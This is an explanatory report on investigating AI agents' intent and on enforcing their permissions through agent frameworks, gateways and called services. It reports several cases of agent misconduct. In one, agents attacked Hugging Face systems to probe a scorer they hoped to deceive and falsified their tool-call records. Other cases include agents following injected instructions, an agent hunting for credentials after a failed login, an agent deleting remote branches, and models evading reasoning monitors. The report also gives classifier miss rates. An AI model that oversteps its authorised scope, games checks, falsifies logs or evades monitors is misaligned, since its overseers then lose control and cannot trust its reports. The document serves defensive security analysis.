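For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They examined about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

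### What the agents declared and what they wrote

An agent can declare a false purpose. The subagent could write "reconciliation" in a purpose field before every read of the ledger, including one it makes for an outsider. In the Hugging Face case, one agent submitted a malicious change to private code and labelled it diagnostics. A declared purpose is weak evidence by itself, but it is still worth recording because a reviewer can compare it with what the agent did next.

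Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and much of this reasoning was frank in METR's transcripts. One agent wrote that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra" (Hugging Face's systems). This is good evidence that the agent had recognized the limit, since a made-up excuse would be unlikely to mention it.

An agent's written reasoning should carry more weight when it shows bad intent than when it shows none. METR found few signs that agents were trying to hide from people, but acknowledges that its searches could have missed stronger examples. In September 2026, OpenAI warned that models of the GPT-6 Astra class could evade its monitors of written reasoning under adversarial conditions, though this finding came largely from tests that instructed the model to do so.

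### Actions and reruns

Actions are usually better evidence of intent than the agent's own explanations because they show what it put effort into. If the subagent reads the whole year's records and then lists three invoices that someone entered in April, the simplest explanation is that it was looking for late entries. If it instead formats all twelve months as a file and looks up an outside address, that explanation no longer fits.

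Judging what an agent intended depends on an accurate record of what it did. METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified parts of their tool call records. All the cases it found were small tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. A log that the agent cannot alter is much stronger evidence.

Investigators can also rerun a task with one thing changed. Ward and colleagues propose a behavioural test of intention that guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent still acts the same way. They applied it to an agent that had learned to play a video game with a coin always at the far end of the level. When other researchers placed the coin directly in front of the agent, it ignored the coin and carried on to the end. The agent had therefore not intended to get the coin, although it had seemed to during training.

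They also tried the method on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When they added that an ambulance was already on its way, it recommended aspirin. Under their definition, the model had intended its first answer to get the user to seek help. These were demonstrations rather than a measured experiment, so they don't show how often the method gives the right answer.

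In one demonstration, GPT-4 translated a French text that contained instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Someone could naively infer that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user, but Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations. The model may not have recognized what the text was until the user named the explosive, or the added sentence may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

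The same difficulty would affect a test of the invoice subagent. An investigator could test whether it was collecting the ledger for an outsider by telling it that the outsider already has a copy. But this might make the model suspicious, and it would then stop for that reason instead. Giving the subagent a complete list of late entries is a cleaner test. If it still reads all twelve months, it had another reason besides completing the list.

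An investigator could remove the supplier's note and run the task again to test whether the note caused the wide read. That is a different question from what the agent intended, but the answer may be more useful to the company, and finding it requires no theory of intention. Language models vary from run to run, so the investigator would need many runs with and without the note. Even then, the reruns would show how the model tends to behave, which may not explain why it read the whole year on the day in question.

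METR could not run such tests on the main model in the Hugging Face case because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and restricted research access.

### METR's finding on motive

METR concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that marked the agents' work, rather than by stealing answers. Part of the evidence comes from 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. METR had other AI agents read their transcripts and tag every motive they found, so one agent could have several motives.

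| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both of the two most common tags. The analysis also assigned each agent a main motive, which was interest in the scorer for about 60% and interest in solutions or other agents' runs for roughly 30%. METR adds that these two motives were often hard to separate, since an agent could want the records of other runs to learn about the scorer.

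The agents' situation also supports METR's conclusion. They had already worked out how to produce the correct answers to their tasks, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer they had reached in the wrong way. If so, stealing the answers would have gained them little, making it largely redundant in Tschantz and colleagues' terms, while learning how the scorer worked might have helped them deceive it.

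The agents' belief was wrong. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had. An auditor who modelled the real scorer would find that the attack served no purpose. To explain the attack, the auditor has to model what the agents believed, as Ward and colleagues' definition also requires.

METR presents the finding cautiously. It did not have time to inspect the tags carefully. It also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyse the transcripts, and that model had itself run about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and could not rule out that the model had misled its researchers. The evidence that nearly all these agents were interested in the scorer seems fairly strong, because it fits both their reasoning and their situation,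 but the 60% and 30% figures are much less secure.

The investigation did not cover where the motive came from, though one researcher mentioned that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why so many joined. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR also wants inquiries of this kind to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. It expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months.

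The agents' instructions limited them to one weakness in one target, so their motive wasn't needed to establish that they had exceeded their task. The motive matters more for preventing a repeat. If the agents mainly wanted to get past the scorer, removing the impossible tasks would probably help more than guarding the answers.

### Blame without a motive

Responsibility doesn't always depend on motive either. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define a degree of blameworthiness that leaves intention out. Let δ be the amount by which action a made a bad outcome more likely than an alternative a′ would have. Let c be the cost of each action, such as time or danger, and N a number larger than any of these costs. Then the blame for choosing a over a′ is

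δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N.

Suppose reading the whole year was certain to put payroll entries in the subagent's input, while searching March and April separately would not have. Then δ = 1. If the separate searches take 2 more units of effort and N is 10, the degree of blame is 1 × (10 − 2)/10 = 0.8. The figures are invented, and the choice of N is a judgment about how far extra effort excuses harm. But the calculation doesn't require knowing why the subagent read the whole year.

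The formula can use probabilities other than the agent's own. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example, a doctor prescribes a drug without reading its warnings, and they would judge the doctor by what the warnings said. A subagent that ignored a clear statement that the search tool returns the whole year would likewise be judged by that statement. The formula also applies to the people who set up the task. If someone at the company could easily have limited ledger.read to March and did not, that person's degree of blame for the exposure may be just as high.

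The formula can assign little blame to each member of a group that causes harm. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe fishermen who together exhaust a fishery. Each expects the others to overfish anyway, so each has little effect on the outcome and receives little blame. An agent that joined the attack on Hugging Face when hundreds of others were already taking part could receive little blame for the same reason. One of those agents reasoned along these lines: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest also judging the group as if it were a single agent. The fishermen together could have saved the fishery, so their joint degree of blame is close to 1, but how to divide it among them remains an open question.

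## What can the agent framework enforce?

The agent framework handles the manager's message, the orchestrator's plan and the wording of each subtask, most of which never reaches the ledger service. It also starts the subagent, so it can set limits before the subagent makes its first call. If the company wants permissions that fit the subtask "list the March invoices that have no ledger entry", the framework is the easiest place to compare the permissions with that wording.

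### The subagent's tools

In Claude Code, a developer describes each type of subagent in a text file. According to Anthropic's documentation, the "tools" field lists what the subagent may use, and "disallowedTools" removes tools it would otherwise receive. For the invoice subtask, the list would contain only the tools for reading invoices and searching the ledger. If the subagent then called the export tool, the call would fail because the subagent doesn't have that tool, regardless of why the model made the call.

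Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports advice that helps with choosing the list. Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute warn against combining three things in one agent: access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with outsiders. With all five of the assistant's permissions, the invoice subagent has all three. The short list removes its way to communicate with outsiders and keeps the other two, which the job requires.

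Frameworks differ in what they give a subagent by default. In *Does a LangGraph subagent inherit its parent's tool permissions?*, Asor (2026) examined five frameworks, four of which appear below. Asor did not examine Hermes Agent, made by the AI company Nous Research.

| Framework | Tools a subagent receives by default | Can it have a tool that its parent lacks? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Nearly all the parent's tools | Yes, if its definition adds a tool server | Documentation, November 2026 |
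| OpenAI Agents SDK | Those in its own definition | Yes | Test of version 0.22.0, September 2026 |
| LangGraph with Deep Agents | Those in its own definition | Yes | Test of Deep Agents 0.7.6, September 2026 |
| Google ADK | Those in its own definition | Yes | Test of version 2.7.1, September 2026 |
| Hermes Agent | The parent's tools, with up to five removed | No, though a plugin can give it another profile's credentials | Documentation, October 2026 |

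In the LangGraph test, a supervising agent had only a tool for writing a brief. Its subagent's definition listed that tool and a web search. The subagent's input included a note with an instruction to search for an internal customer list, and the search ran, although the supervisor had no search tool. In the OpenAI and Google frameworks, a subagent ran an export tool that its parent lacked. Asor scripted the model's calls, so the tests show what the frameworks permit but not how often a real model would follow such a note. He promotes a library that adds the missing check, but he has published his scripts, so others can repeat the tests.

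He examined Claude Code version 2.1.258 without running it live, and the current documentation differs from his findings on two points. He concluded that a subagent's tools could not exceed its parent's, but Anthropic describes a field that connects a subagent to tool servers the main conversation doesn't have. He also found that a subagent could be set to skip approval prompts while its parent still asked for approval, but Claude Code has ignored that setting since version 2.1.267.

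A subagent with more tools than its parent isn't necessarily a mistake. CrewAI, another framework in Asor's tests, has a mode in which a manager agent assigns all the work and may have no tools of its own. If its workers had to follow the attenuation rule, they would have no tools either. In frameworks of this kind, a handover sends work to a specialist, so each specialist's limit is whatever the developer wrote in its definition.

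Claude Code and Hermes Agent tie a subagent's tools more closely to its parent's, but not to what its task needs. Claude Code gives background subagents fewer built-in tools but lets them keep every tool from an MCP server. If the ledger and the mail system were connected that way, the invoice subagent could still change or export the ledger and send mail. Hermes Agent blocks subagents from using its own tools for delegating, questioning the user, writing to shared memory, sending messages and scheduling jobs, although developers can let some subagents delegate. According to Nous Research's *Subagent Delegation*, the model cannot choose a subagent's tools for each call. The orchestrator therefore cannot grant extra tools if it is misled, or withhold tools that the task does not need.

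### Approval modes

A framework can also decide which calls need a person's approval. Claude Code has several permission modes for this. In Manual mode it asks before most changes, and in bypassPermissions mode it asks about almost nothing.

Anthropic's documentation says that if the main conversation is in bypassPermissions, auto mode or a mode that accepts file edits, every subagent runs in the same mode, whatever its own definition says. If a developer sets the invoice subagent to ask before every change, that setting has no effect in a session that started in auto mode, which is now the usual default. To restrict one subagent further, the developer has to shorten its tool list or add a check on its calls.

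An approval can also apply more widely than the user expects. When a background subagent asks for permission and the user allows the action for the rest of the session, Claude Code allows it throughout the session, including in the main conversation. If the manager gave the invoice subagent session-long permission to export the batched entries, the orchestrator could also export them without asking.

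### Context passed down and back

In Claude Code and Hermes Agent, a subagent normally starts without the earlier conversation. It receives a message from the orchestrator and some standing material, such as a project's instruction files. Claude Code also has forks, which are subagents that receive the whole conversation and all the parent's tools. The model can start a fork without being asked, unless someone turns this feature off.

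OpenAI explains that when one agent hands over to another in its Agents SDK, the new agent sees the whole conversation history unless the developer sets an input filter. OpenAI's *Handoffs* describes this filter as a function that changes the input passed to the next agent. It can remove confidential messages, but it has no effect on tools. Asor confirmed this by writing a filter that deleted the entire history and finding that the new agent still ran the export tool.

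OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* advises developers to split off a specialist only when the work needs different instructions, tools or policy. The invoice subtask meets this condition because it needs fewer tools.

The framework also controls how the orchestrator receives a subagent's report. Claude Code labels the report as the subagent's own words, which carry no authority from the user. This would help if the invoice subagent reported that "finance has approved an export" after reading the claim on an invoice. Claude Code also scans the report for text that imitates Claude Code's own messages and marks it. But the orchestrator's model may still act on the report, and Anthropic notes that the scan is no substitute for restricting what a subagent can reach.

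In Deep Agents, the supervisor receives a single message from the subagent, which can leave out some of what the subagent did. In the LangGraph test, the subagent reported that the brief was written but not that it had searched for a customer list. The developer has to log the tool calls to detect such a search.

### Depth and steps

By default, Claude Code allows three layers of subagents below the main conversation and up to 20 subagents at once, with no limit on the total for a session. Hermes Agent allows one layer, ten subagents at once and 250 turns per subagent. An invoice subagent running in Hermes Agent therefore could not start another agent to copy out the scanned invoices unless someone raised the layer limit.

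Nous Research explains the depth limit mainly by cost, since giving each agent three subagents puts 27 agents in the third layer. Fewer layers also mean fewer handovers at which the manager's limits can get lost. But a limit on steps is a poor substitute for a limit on permissions, because an agent can export the ledger in one step.

### Checks on each call

A tool list can include or exclude the ledger's search tool, but it can't restrict the search to March. A framework needs to examine each call to do that. Claude Code lets developers write hooks, which are programs that can run before a tool call and block it. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, a subagent queries a database through a shell (a tool that runs commands on the computer), and a script checks each command first and blocks any that would change the data. A similar script could reject ledger searches for any month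 except March, and the developer could attach it only to the invoice subagent.

According to Anthropic, hooks run before the other permission checks, followed by deny rules, rules that require asking the user, the permission mode and allow rules. Deny rules apply in every mode, but in Claude Code they cover the main conversation as well as its subagents, so a rule against exporting the ledger would also stop the orchestrator.

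Small mistakes can disable these limits without warning. On macOS and Linux, the hook fails and blocks nothing if the developer forgets to make its script executable. Claude Code ignores field names it doesn't recognize, so a developer who misspells "tools" gets a subagent with all the inherited tools. A sensible precaution is to have the subagent attempt a forbidden call and check whether the framework refuses it.

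Asor added a check to LangGraph, in about twelve lines of code, that refuses any tool whose name isn't on the parent's list. In a repeat of the first test, the subagent wrote the brief but could not search the web. His library also compares amounts and lifetimes. When a subagent requested web access, an administrative export, 10,000 rows and 9,999 seconds, it received web search, 50 rows and 3,600 seconds.

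Both versions enforce the parent's limits, not the task's, so a developer would still have to decide that listing invoices doesn't require an export. Every subagent's definition must also include the check, because a subagent without it runs unchecked.

Some settings look like checks but affect only what the model reads. One in Google's ADK is supposed to stop an agent from transferring work to its peers, but it works by changing the instructions and the list of agent names that the model receives. In Asor's test, a scripted model named a peer anyway, and the framework made the transfer.

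### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode adds an intent-aware check to these static ones. According to Anthropic's November 2026 documentation, a classifier reviews risky calls, the orchestrator's delegations and the subagent's finished work.

In an incident at Anthropic that closely resembles task narrowing, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Anthropic says the classifier caught the mismatch.

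The classifier works in two stages. A quick first stage answers only yes or no and tends to block when in doubt. If it blocks a call, a second stage considers the same information with written reasoning and may allow the call after all. Anthropic measured the errors on three sets of calls:

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless call blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
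| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | Dangerous call allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Dangerous call allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the needless refusals but lets through more than twice as many dangerous calls. The 17% miss rate is about nine misses in 52, which is compatible with a true rate of roughly 9% to 30%. Even with a needless refusal rate of 0.4%, the chance of at least one in 100 calls would be 1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰, or about 33%, if errors were independent. Claude Code makes this tolerable by returning the refusal to the agent, which can try something else.

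Later tests gave very different figures. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Apollo had shared some of the attacks with Anthropic beforehand, but the classifier also improved on a set that Anthropic never saw.

besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes a much less favourable stress test with 128 scenarios, which varied features such as the number of objects at risk. Auto mode missed 115 of the 142 actions it should have blocked, or 81%, and blocked 22 of 111 harmless ones. Part of the explanation is that it allows some actions, such as edits inside the project folder, without asking the classifier. Among the 160 actions of the kind that the classifier does review, the miss rate was still 70%. With results ranging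 from 5.7% to 81%, the error rate clearly depends on the kind of request, and a finance department could not take any of these figures as its own.

Auto mode is also designed to stop dangerous actions, but an unnecessary action isn't always dangerous. The classifier first checks an action against its block rules, which cover actions such as destroying data, weakening security and sending secrets outside. If the invoice subagent searched the whole year's ledger, the search would probably match none of these rules, unless the company had listed the ledger as a sensitive location.

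If the manager writes "don't change the ledger", the classifier blocks changes until she lifts the restriction. But the classifier finds that instruction by rereading the conversation, and the instruction can disappear when Claude Code shortens older parts of a long session. Anthropic therefore recommends a deny rule for any restriction that must be guaranteed.

A misled agent might also try several versions of a blocked call. If each had an independent 17% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success would be 43% in three attempts and 98% in twenty. The true figures are probably lower because real attempts resemble each other. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in total. According to Anthropic's original account, unattended runs shut down at that point. According to the later documentation, the agent keeps working and only the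 blocked action is refused, so unattended runs now depend more on the classifier.

### Ways around the framework

A subagent with a shell can do things for which it has no declared tool. A shell command can write to a file, for instance, if the permission checks allow it. Yet Anthropic's documentation describes a subagent that has only a shell and tools for reading and searching files as unable to edit or write files. Hermes Agent also lets subagents keep a terminal and a tool that runs program code.

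In the invoice example, a subagent without the export tool could still send a request to the ledger from the shell if it found a token. Anthropic describes an incident in which an agent whose login failed began searching configuration files and environment variables for other credentials. Asor warns that his checks cannot detect credentials that a process already holds, or calls in a developer's code that bypass the framework. The company would have to keep the ledger token out of the subagent's reach or restrict the subagent's network access from outside the framework.

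The tool list also depends on someone writing it. In Claude Code, leaving it out is easiest and gives the subagent nearly everything. Users' approval settings suggest that many would choose convenience. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypassPermissions mode as of June 2026. The users were mostly developers working on code, so finance staff might behave differently, though they would probably be no more willing to write permission lists.

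Finally, a framework controls only the agents it runs. Suppose the assistant asks a supplier's agent for copies of the missing invoices. The supplier's framework gives that agent its tools, and the company can't inspect them or remove any. The company's framework can limit only the text and access tokens it sends and what its agents may do with the answer.

### Restraint by the model

Incidents inside Anthropic give companies a reason not to rely on the model to stay within its task, even if doing so would save some of this work. In one from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work on a program's code. The agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server, although the user may have meant only the local ones. The incident shows that a model can misjudge how far a request goes, though a single case can't show how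 often models overstep.

Rittenhouse and Johnson go further, writing that "The model is never the control." They argue that people can talk a model out of its instructions, so a separate program should evaluate every tool call and refuse any that no rule allows. Help Net Security points out that such a check still works when the model misbehaves or someone has tampered with its prompt. This argument is convincing for limits that have to hold. It also counts against relying on auto mode alone, because auto mode's classifier is a model too, although it doesn't see the documents that might have misled the agent.

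A model's own restraint is still worth having, because it leaves fewer dangerous calls for the framework to catch. Suppose a subagent attempts a dangerous call in 1% of runs and the classifier misses 17% of them. About one run in 590 would then end in harm. If the subagent made such attempts a tenth as often, the figure would be one in 5,900, provided the classifier caught the same share. It might catch a smaller share, since the remaining attempts could be the ones that look most reasonable.

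A test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs shows how much the choice of model can matter. The testers ran each of 72 scenarios with injected instructions ten times. Without extra safeguards, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models and 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's automatic review reduced its rate to 5.83%, a smaller effect than the difference between the models. Auto mode reduced Anthropic's already low rate to zero. The attacks had been developed against an older Claude model, which should not have favoured the newer ones. However, the test measured only resistance to attackers, and a model that resists them may still overstep in an effort to be helpful.

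A subagent's restraint also matters for calls that its permissions allow, such as searching the whole year's ledger for a subtask that concerns only March. When subagents seldom go beyond their tasks, refusals are rare enough that someone at the company can investigate each one.

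## What can a gateway or the called service enforce?

The agent framework often runs on the same computer as its agents, so a subagent with a shell may be able to bypass it. A gateway runs on a separate server. If the only route to the ledger passes through the gateway, the invoice subagent can't skip the gateway's checks or edit its rules. The subagent can't bypass or change the ledger service's own checks either. But the gateway and the ledger service have much less information than the framework about what the manager asked for.

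### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) examined how the US Air Force could let people with different security clearances share one computer. The study's expert panel worried most about a malicious user who writes a program to get past the operating system's controls. Commercial systems of the time had controls against accidents but not against deliberate attacks. Companies that use agents have a similar problem, because an agent that follows an injected instruction is already inside the system and can often write and run programs.

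The study's answer was the reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a user or program to reach data. It has to meet three demands:

- Every attempt goes through it.
- No user or program can tamper with it.
- It is small enough for people to examine fully and verify.

Tests alone cannot replace the third. According to the panel, every known test team that had tried to break into such systems had succeeded, and a failed attempt would not have shown that a system was secure.

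A line in the subagent's prompt that forbids exporting the ledger meets none of these demands. The model may overlook it, injected text may override it, and nobody can verify a language model by reading through it. A gateway can meet all three, but only if the company closes every other route to the ledger, including direct connections from the subagent's shell, keeps the agents off the gateway's own computer, and limits the gateway to simple comparisons, such as whether a tool is on a list. A gateway that uses a language model to judge whether each call fits the manager's request may catch more, but it no longer meets the third demand.

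The panel also warned that adding security to a finished system was unlikely to work, because the controls have to cover what the system itself does on a user's behalf. A gateway in front of an existing ledger is one such addition. It can refuse a call to the search tool, but if the ledger marks entries as reviewed whenever someone searches for them, the gateway cannot allow the search without also allowing that change.

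### One call, two possible purposes

A request to export the year's ledger reaches the gateway in the same form whether the manager wants the file for her auditors or the subagent has gone beyond the March invoices.

Bucci, Caballero and Karp, in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, point out that credentials record what someone may do but not why. They call a related failure "ghost execution", in which credentials keep authorizing actions after the task has ended. The checks don't catch this because they have no information about the task. Surapani and colleagues found the same gap in the documentation of Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for running agents. Amazon's permission system checks every call and can trace it to the agent's role, but not to the person who gave the agent the task.

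The gateway therefore needs a trustworthy source for the purpose. The subagent is a poor choice, since it could write "requested by the auditors" next to any call. The framework is a better one, because it has the manager's original message. It could sign a short statement, such as "read only, March", for the gateway to verify. The signature would show that the statement came from the framework unaltered, but not that the framework had interpreted the manager's message correctly.

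### A message to Alice and a message to Bob

A limit can also get lost after someone has written it down correctly. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user lets an agent send one approved summary to Alice. The system records a policy that names both the summary and the recipient, but then issues a credential with only the permission "may send mail". When the agent sends a message to Bob, the mail service verifies the credential, finds the permission and delivers the message. The service has made no mistake, because nothing it received mentioned Alice.

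Zhou and Zhang state a condition that rules this out, which is that every effect the controls allow must be one that the approved policy allows. Let P be the policy and M(P) the credentials and rules that put it into practice. Let E(M(P)) be everything those credentials and rules would let through, and ⟦P⟧ everything the policy allows. Because the two sides may use different terms, let α translate a concrete effect, such as a message to a certain address, into the terms of the policy. The condition is then

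α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧.

In the example, ⟦P⟧ contains a single effect, sending S to Alice. The credential would allow any message to anyone, including Bob, so the condition fails. It fails even if the agent never writes to Bob, because it depends only on what the controls would allow. An auditor can therefore find the fault before anything goes wrong. A system that blocks everything outside ⟦P⟧ satisfies the condition even if it also blocks some permitted messages, though the user then loses some useful work.

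The company can fix the fault by having either the mail service or a gateway in front of it check the recipient and the content. The recipient is easier to check. For the invoices, a gateway could let the assistant send only to Priya's address from the start. The summary does not exist yet when the manager makes her request, so she would have to approve the finished draft before the gateway could compare the content with it.

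The message sent must also be the one that passed the check. Bucci and colleagues describe a system that signed the permissions and the request separately, which let an attacker attach a different request to a valid set of permissions. The developers fixed this with one signature that covers both.

To apply the condition, a program also needs an accurate description of what each tool does. Zhou and Zhang suggest "effect contracts", which would list the data a tool may read or send, the possible recipients, and any changes it may make elsewhere. If a charting tool starts sending figures to an outside service, its name and arguments may stay the same, but its contract has to change. The program will miss violations if a contract omits a real effect, and block harmless work if it lists one the tool can't have. Zhou and Zhang propose this as a direction for design and report no tests.

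### Objections to relying on a gateway

Biometric Update's *AI agent delegation via MCP has gaps a Murderbot could walk through* reports a talk by Michael Schwartz, founder of the identity software company Gluu. Schwartz objects that enforcing security at a gateway implies trusting all the traffic beyond it, which the widely used "zero trust" approach is supposed to avoid. He wants every service to have its own policy engine, a program that decides whether to allow a request, and to keep its own log of decisions.

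This is a good argument against making the gateway the only check. If a subagent finds a ledger token and a direct route to the ledger, the gateway's rules have no effect, while a check inside the ledger still works. But most services already check tokens, so a company that adds a gateway doesn't have to trust everything behind it. A policy engine in the ledger would also have no more information about the manager's purpose than the gateway. And a company can rarely install a policy engine in a service that another company runs. *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026), a paper from Google's parent company, Alphabet, calls on providers of online services to let customers connect their own policy checks, which suggests that many don't yet allow it.

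Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, takes nearly the opposite view. Tallam faults current systems for letting each part decide separately with only some of the context, and would have one component decide, using the user's intent, the chain of delegations and what has happened in the session. Controls on the network, identities, devices and data would then carry out the decision, and an action would go ahead only if every applicable control had enforced its part of the decision.

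The two positions are easier to reconcile if deciding and enforcing are separate jobs. A central program could decide whether to allow each request, and the ledger could refuse any request that arrives without a valid decision. Bucci and colleagues recommend this separation because the enforcing program can reject malformed requests before they reach the deciding one, and because investigators can compare what one decided with what the other did.

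Some gateways hold the credentials and attach them to an agent's requests, so the agent never has a secret to leak. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker, the chief technology officer of KloudStax, warns that this concentrates the agent's authority instead of removing it. A gateway that attaches a credential to any request is a confused deputy. If the supplier's note led the invoice subagent to request an export, the gateway would supply the token needed for the export. If all the agents share one credential behind the gateway, the logs also cannot show which agent made a request.

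Thakker still recommends such gateways, provided that each agent has its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and that the gateway sends requests only to listed destinations and obtains a short-lived credential for each call. For services that accept only a permanent key, he considers a gateway the only way to keep the key away from the agent. These measures reduce the damage that one misled agent can do. They help less if an attacker takes over the gateway, because the attacker could then request credentials in the name of any agent.

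Delay is a weaker objection, at least for simple checks. Muruaga's gateway took well under a millisecond per check. Tallam reports a few millionths of a second for the core of a policy engine, but that test covered Tallam's own implementation, not a complete system. Surapani and colleagues estimate tens to hundreds of milliseconds for checks that consider the task, the chain of delegations and the source of each argument. At 100 milliseconds per check, 200 calls would take 20 seconds longer. A system could send only unusual or risky calls to the slow check, but an attacker could overload it by producing many borderline calls.

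The loss of privacy is harder to avoid. The gateway must see the manager's request to compare calls with it, and the request might mention a dispute with a supplier or a colleague's illness. Surapani and colleagues note that a complete record of an agent's work can contain health or legal information about people who had no part in the task. The framework could send the gateway only "read only, March" instead of the full message, but then the gateway couldn't check whether the framework had worked out those limits correctly. The company therefore has to choose between more privacy and a more independent check.

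### Cloudflare's Agent Access Model

Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model* describes an architecture that combines several checks outside the language model. Cloudflare published the paper in August 2026 and has an interest in the design because it sells network security services. Silverlock argues that much current work tries to make each access decision smarter, and proposes instead to give the agent fewer capabilities so that there is less to decide.

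The architecture starts with a task template, which a person writes once for each kind of task. A template for reconciliation might let an agent read three tables and post to one chat channel. When a task starts, an access engine keeps only the permissions shared by the template, whoever started the task, and the agent service. It then applies the data owners' and the company's rules. The result is a ceiling for the whole task. The agent can ask for less but never for more, and if the task turns out to need more, someone has to authorize a new task.

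A second component issues a credential that expires no later than the task does. The credential works only with a key that the framework holds, so a stolen copy is useless by itself. Silverlock points out that the proof used by DPoP, the OAuth extension that provides this protection, covers the type of request and the web address but not the contents. The proof would therefore stay valid if a program changed the recipient from Alice to Bob. To prevent this, the framework has to finalize the complete request, have the access engine authorize it, and send it unchanged.

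Two checks then apply while the agent works. The framework checks tools and arguments and refuses anything the task's policy does not name. A network check limits which destinations the agent's computer can connect to, including connections made by programs the agent starts from a shell. If a fault in the framework lets a bad call through, the network check may still block it. The two checks are not fully independent, because they use the same policy and the same record of the task's state. If that shared system fails, both checks have to refuse everything.

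The most distinctive part is the "Trust Ratchet", which removes permissions before the agent receives protected data. The company decides beforehand which data trigger it and which permissions it removes. When the agent requests such data, the framework withholds the response until every check has confirmed the narrower limits. Nobody can restore the lost permissions during the task, not even someone with approval authority. Work that needs them has to start as a new task, and if protected data are carried into that task, the same restrictions normally apply there.

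Silverlock's example resembles the manager's request. Every night, an agent collects a report from a payment processor, compares it with two ledgers and posts a summary for the finance team. The agent's permission ceiling also includes a tool for opening support cases with the processor.

1. The task starts with a ten-minute limit, and the ceiling names each permitted operation.
2. The agent requests the processor's report, which the company has classified as protected. Before the agent receives it, the system removes access to the processor and to the support tool. Only the two ledgers and the message to the finance team remain.
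3. A note in one ledger tells the agent to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to, but the framework refuses because the tool is no longer available. If the agent tries to connect to the processor directly, the network refuses as well.

The agent also cannot put the account history in the summary, because it can only post a result in a fixed format, with a status and some totals but no free text. A list of permitted recipients alone would not prevent this, since the agent could still write confidential details into a message to someone on the list.

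The manager's request would fit less well, because she wants to know why the figures differ, and a status and some totals can't hold that explanation. If the company allowed free text, the summary could reach only Priya but could contain anything the assistant had read. The batched invoices would also cause a problem if the template didn't include ledger.export. The assistant would have to stop and wait for someone to authorize a new task, even though the need was real. Silverlock accepts such refusals and treats them as evidence for improving the template.

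The system compares templates with what agents did. It suggests removing permissions that many successful runs never used, and adding one when tasks repeatedly fail for lack of it. A person decides whether to accept each suggestion, and any change applies only to future tasks. Silverlock warns against relying on repeated refusals alone, because an attacker can keep attempting a forbidden action until it looks routine. An unused permission may also be there for a rare emergency.

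Silverlock does not claim to have solved the case of an agent that works for several people at once. Suppose two colleagues use the same assistant in a shared channel, but only one of them may see revenue figures. If the assistant uses what it read for that colleague to answer the other, it leaks the figures. Limiting it to what both may see would make it less useful to the colleague with more access. Silverlock knows of no widely used system that fully handles this.

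### Logs kept outside the agent

The Agent Access Model also includes an activity log that doesn't depend on the model's account of its own work, because the access engine, the framework, the network check and the other components each keep their own records. An attacker who misleads an agent can also influence its reports, so Silverlock would let those reports add to the components' records but not replace them. The falsified tool call records that METR found after the attack on Hugging Face support this precaution.

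Each log entry identifies the task, the person or system that started it, the component that made the decision, and the data involved, so an investigator could look up everything that agents had done on the manager's behalf. It also records whether the agent read, created, changed or deleted something. Ordinary application logs often don't distinguish reads from changes, even though an agent that changes ten thousand ledger records poses a very different risk from one that reads ten thousand.

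The log covers only what passes through the checks. If the traffic is encrypted, the network check can record that the subagent contacted the ledger but not which months it requested. Even if the agent can't reach the log, others might alter it, so the storage system has to make later changes detectable. According to Silverlock, logs can be useful without storing every prompt and response. Leaving these out protects the manager's privacy, but investigators who later want to know why the subagent exported the ledger may not have what it wrote before the call.

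### Google's Beyond Zero

Google is developing an architecture called Beyond Zero, which also checks each action on each piece of data. Silverlock says that Beyond Zero uses a reasoning engine in each authorization decision, while the Agent Access Model limits what such an engine has to judge.

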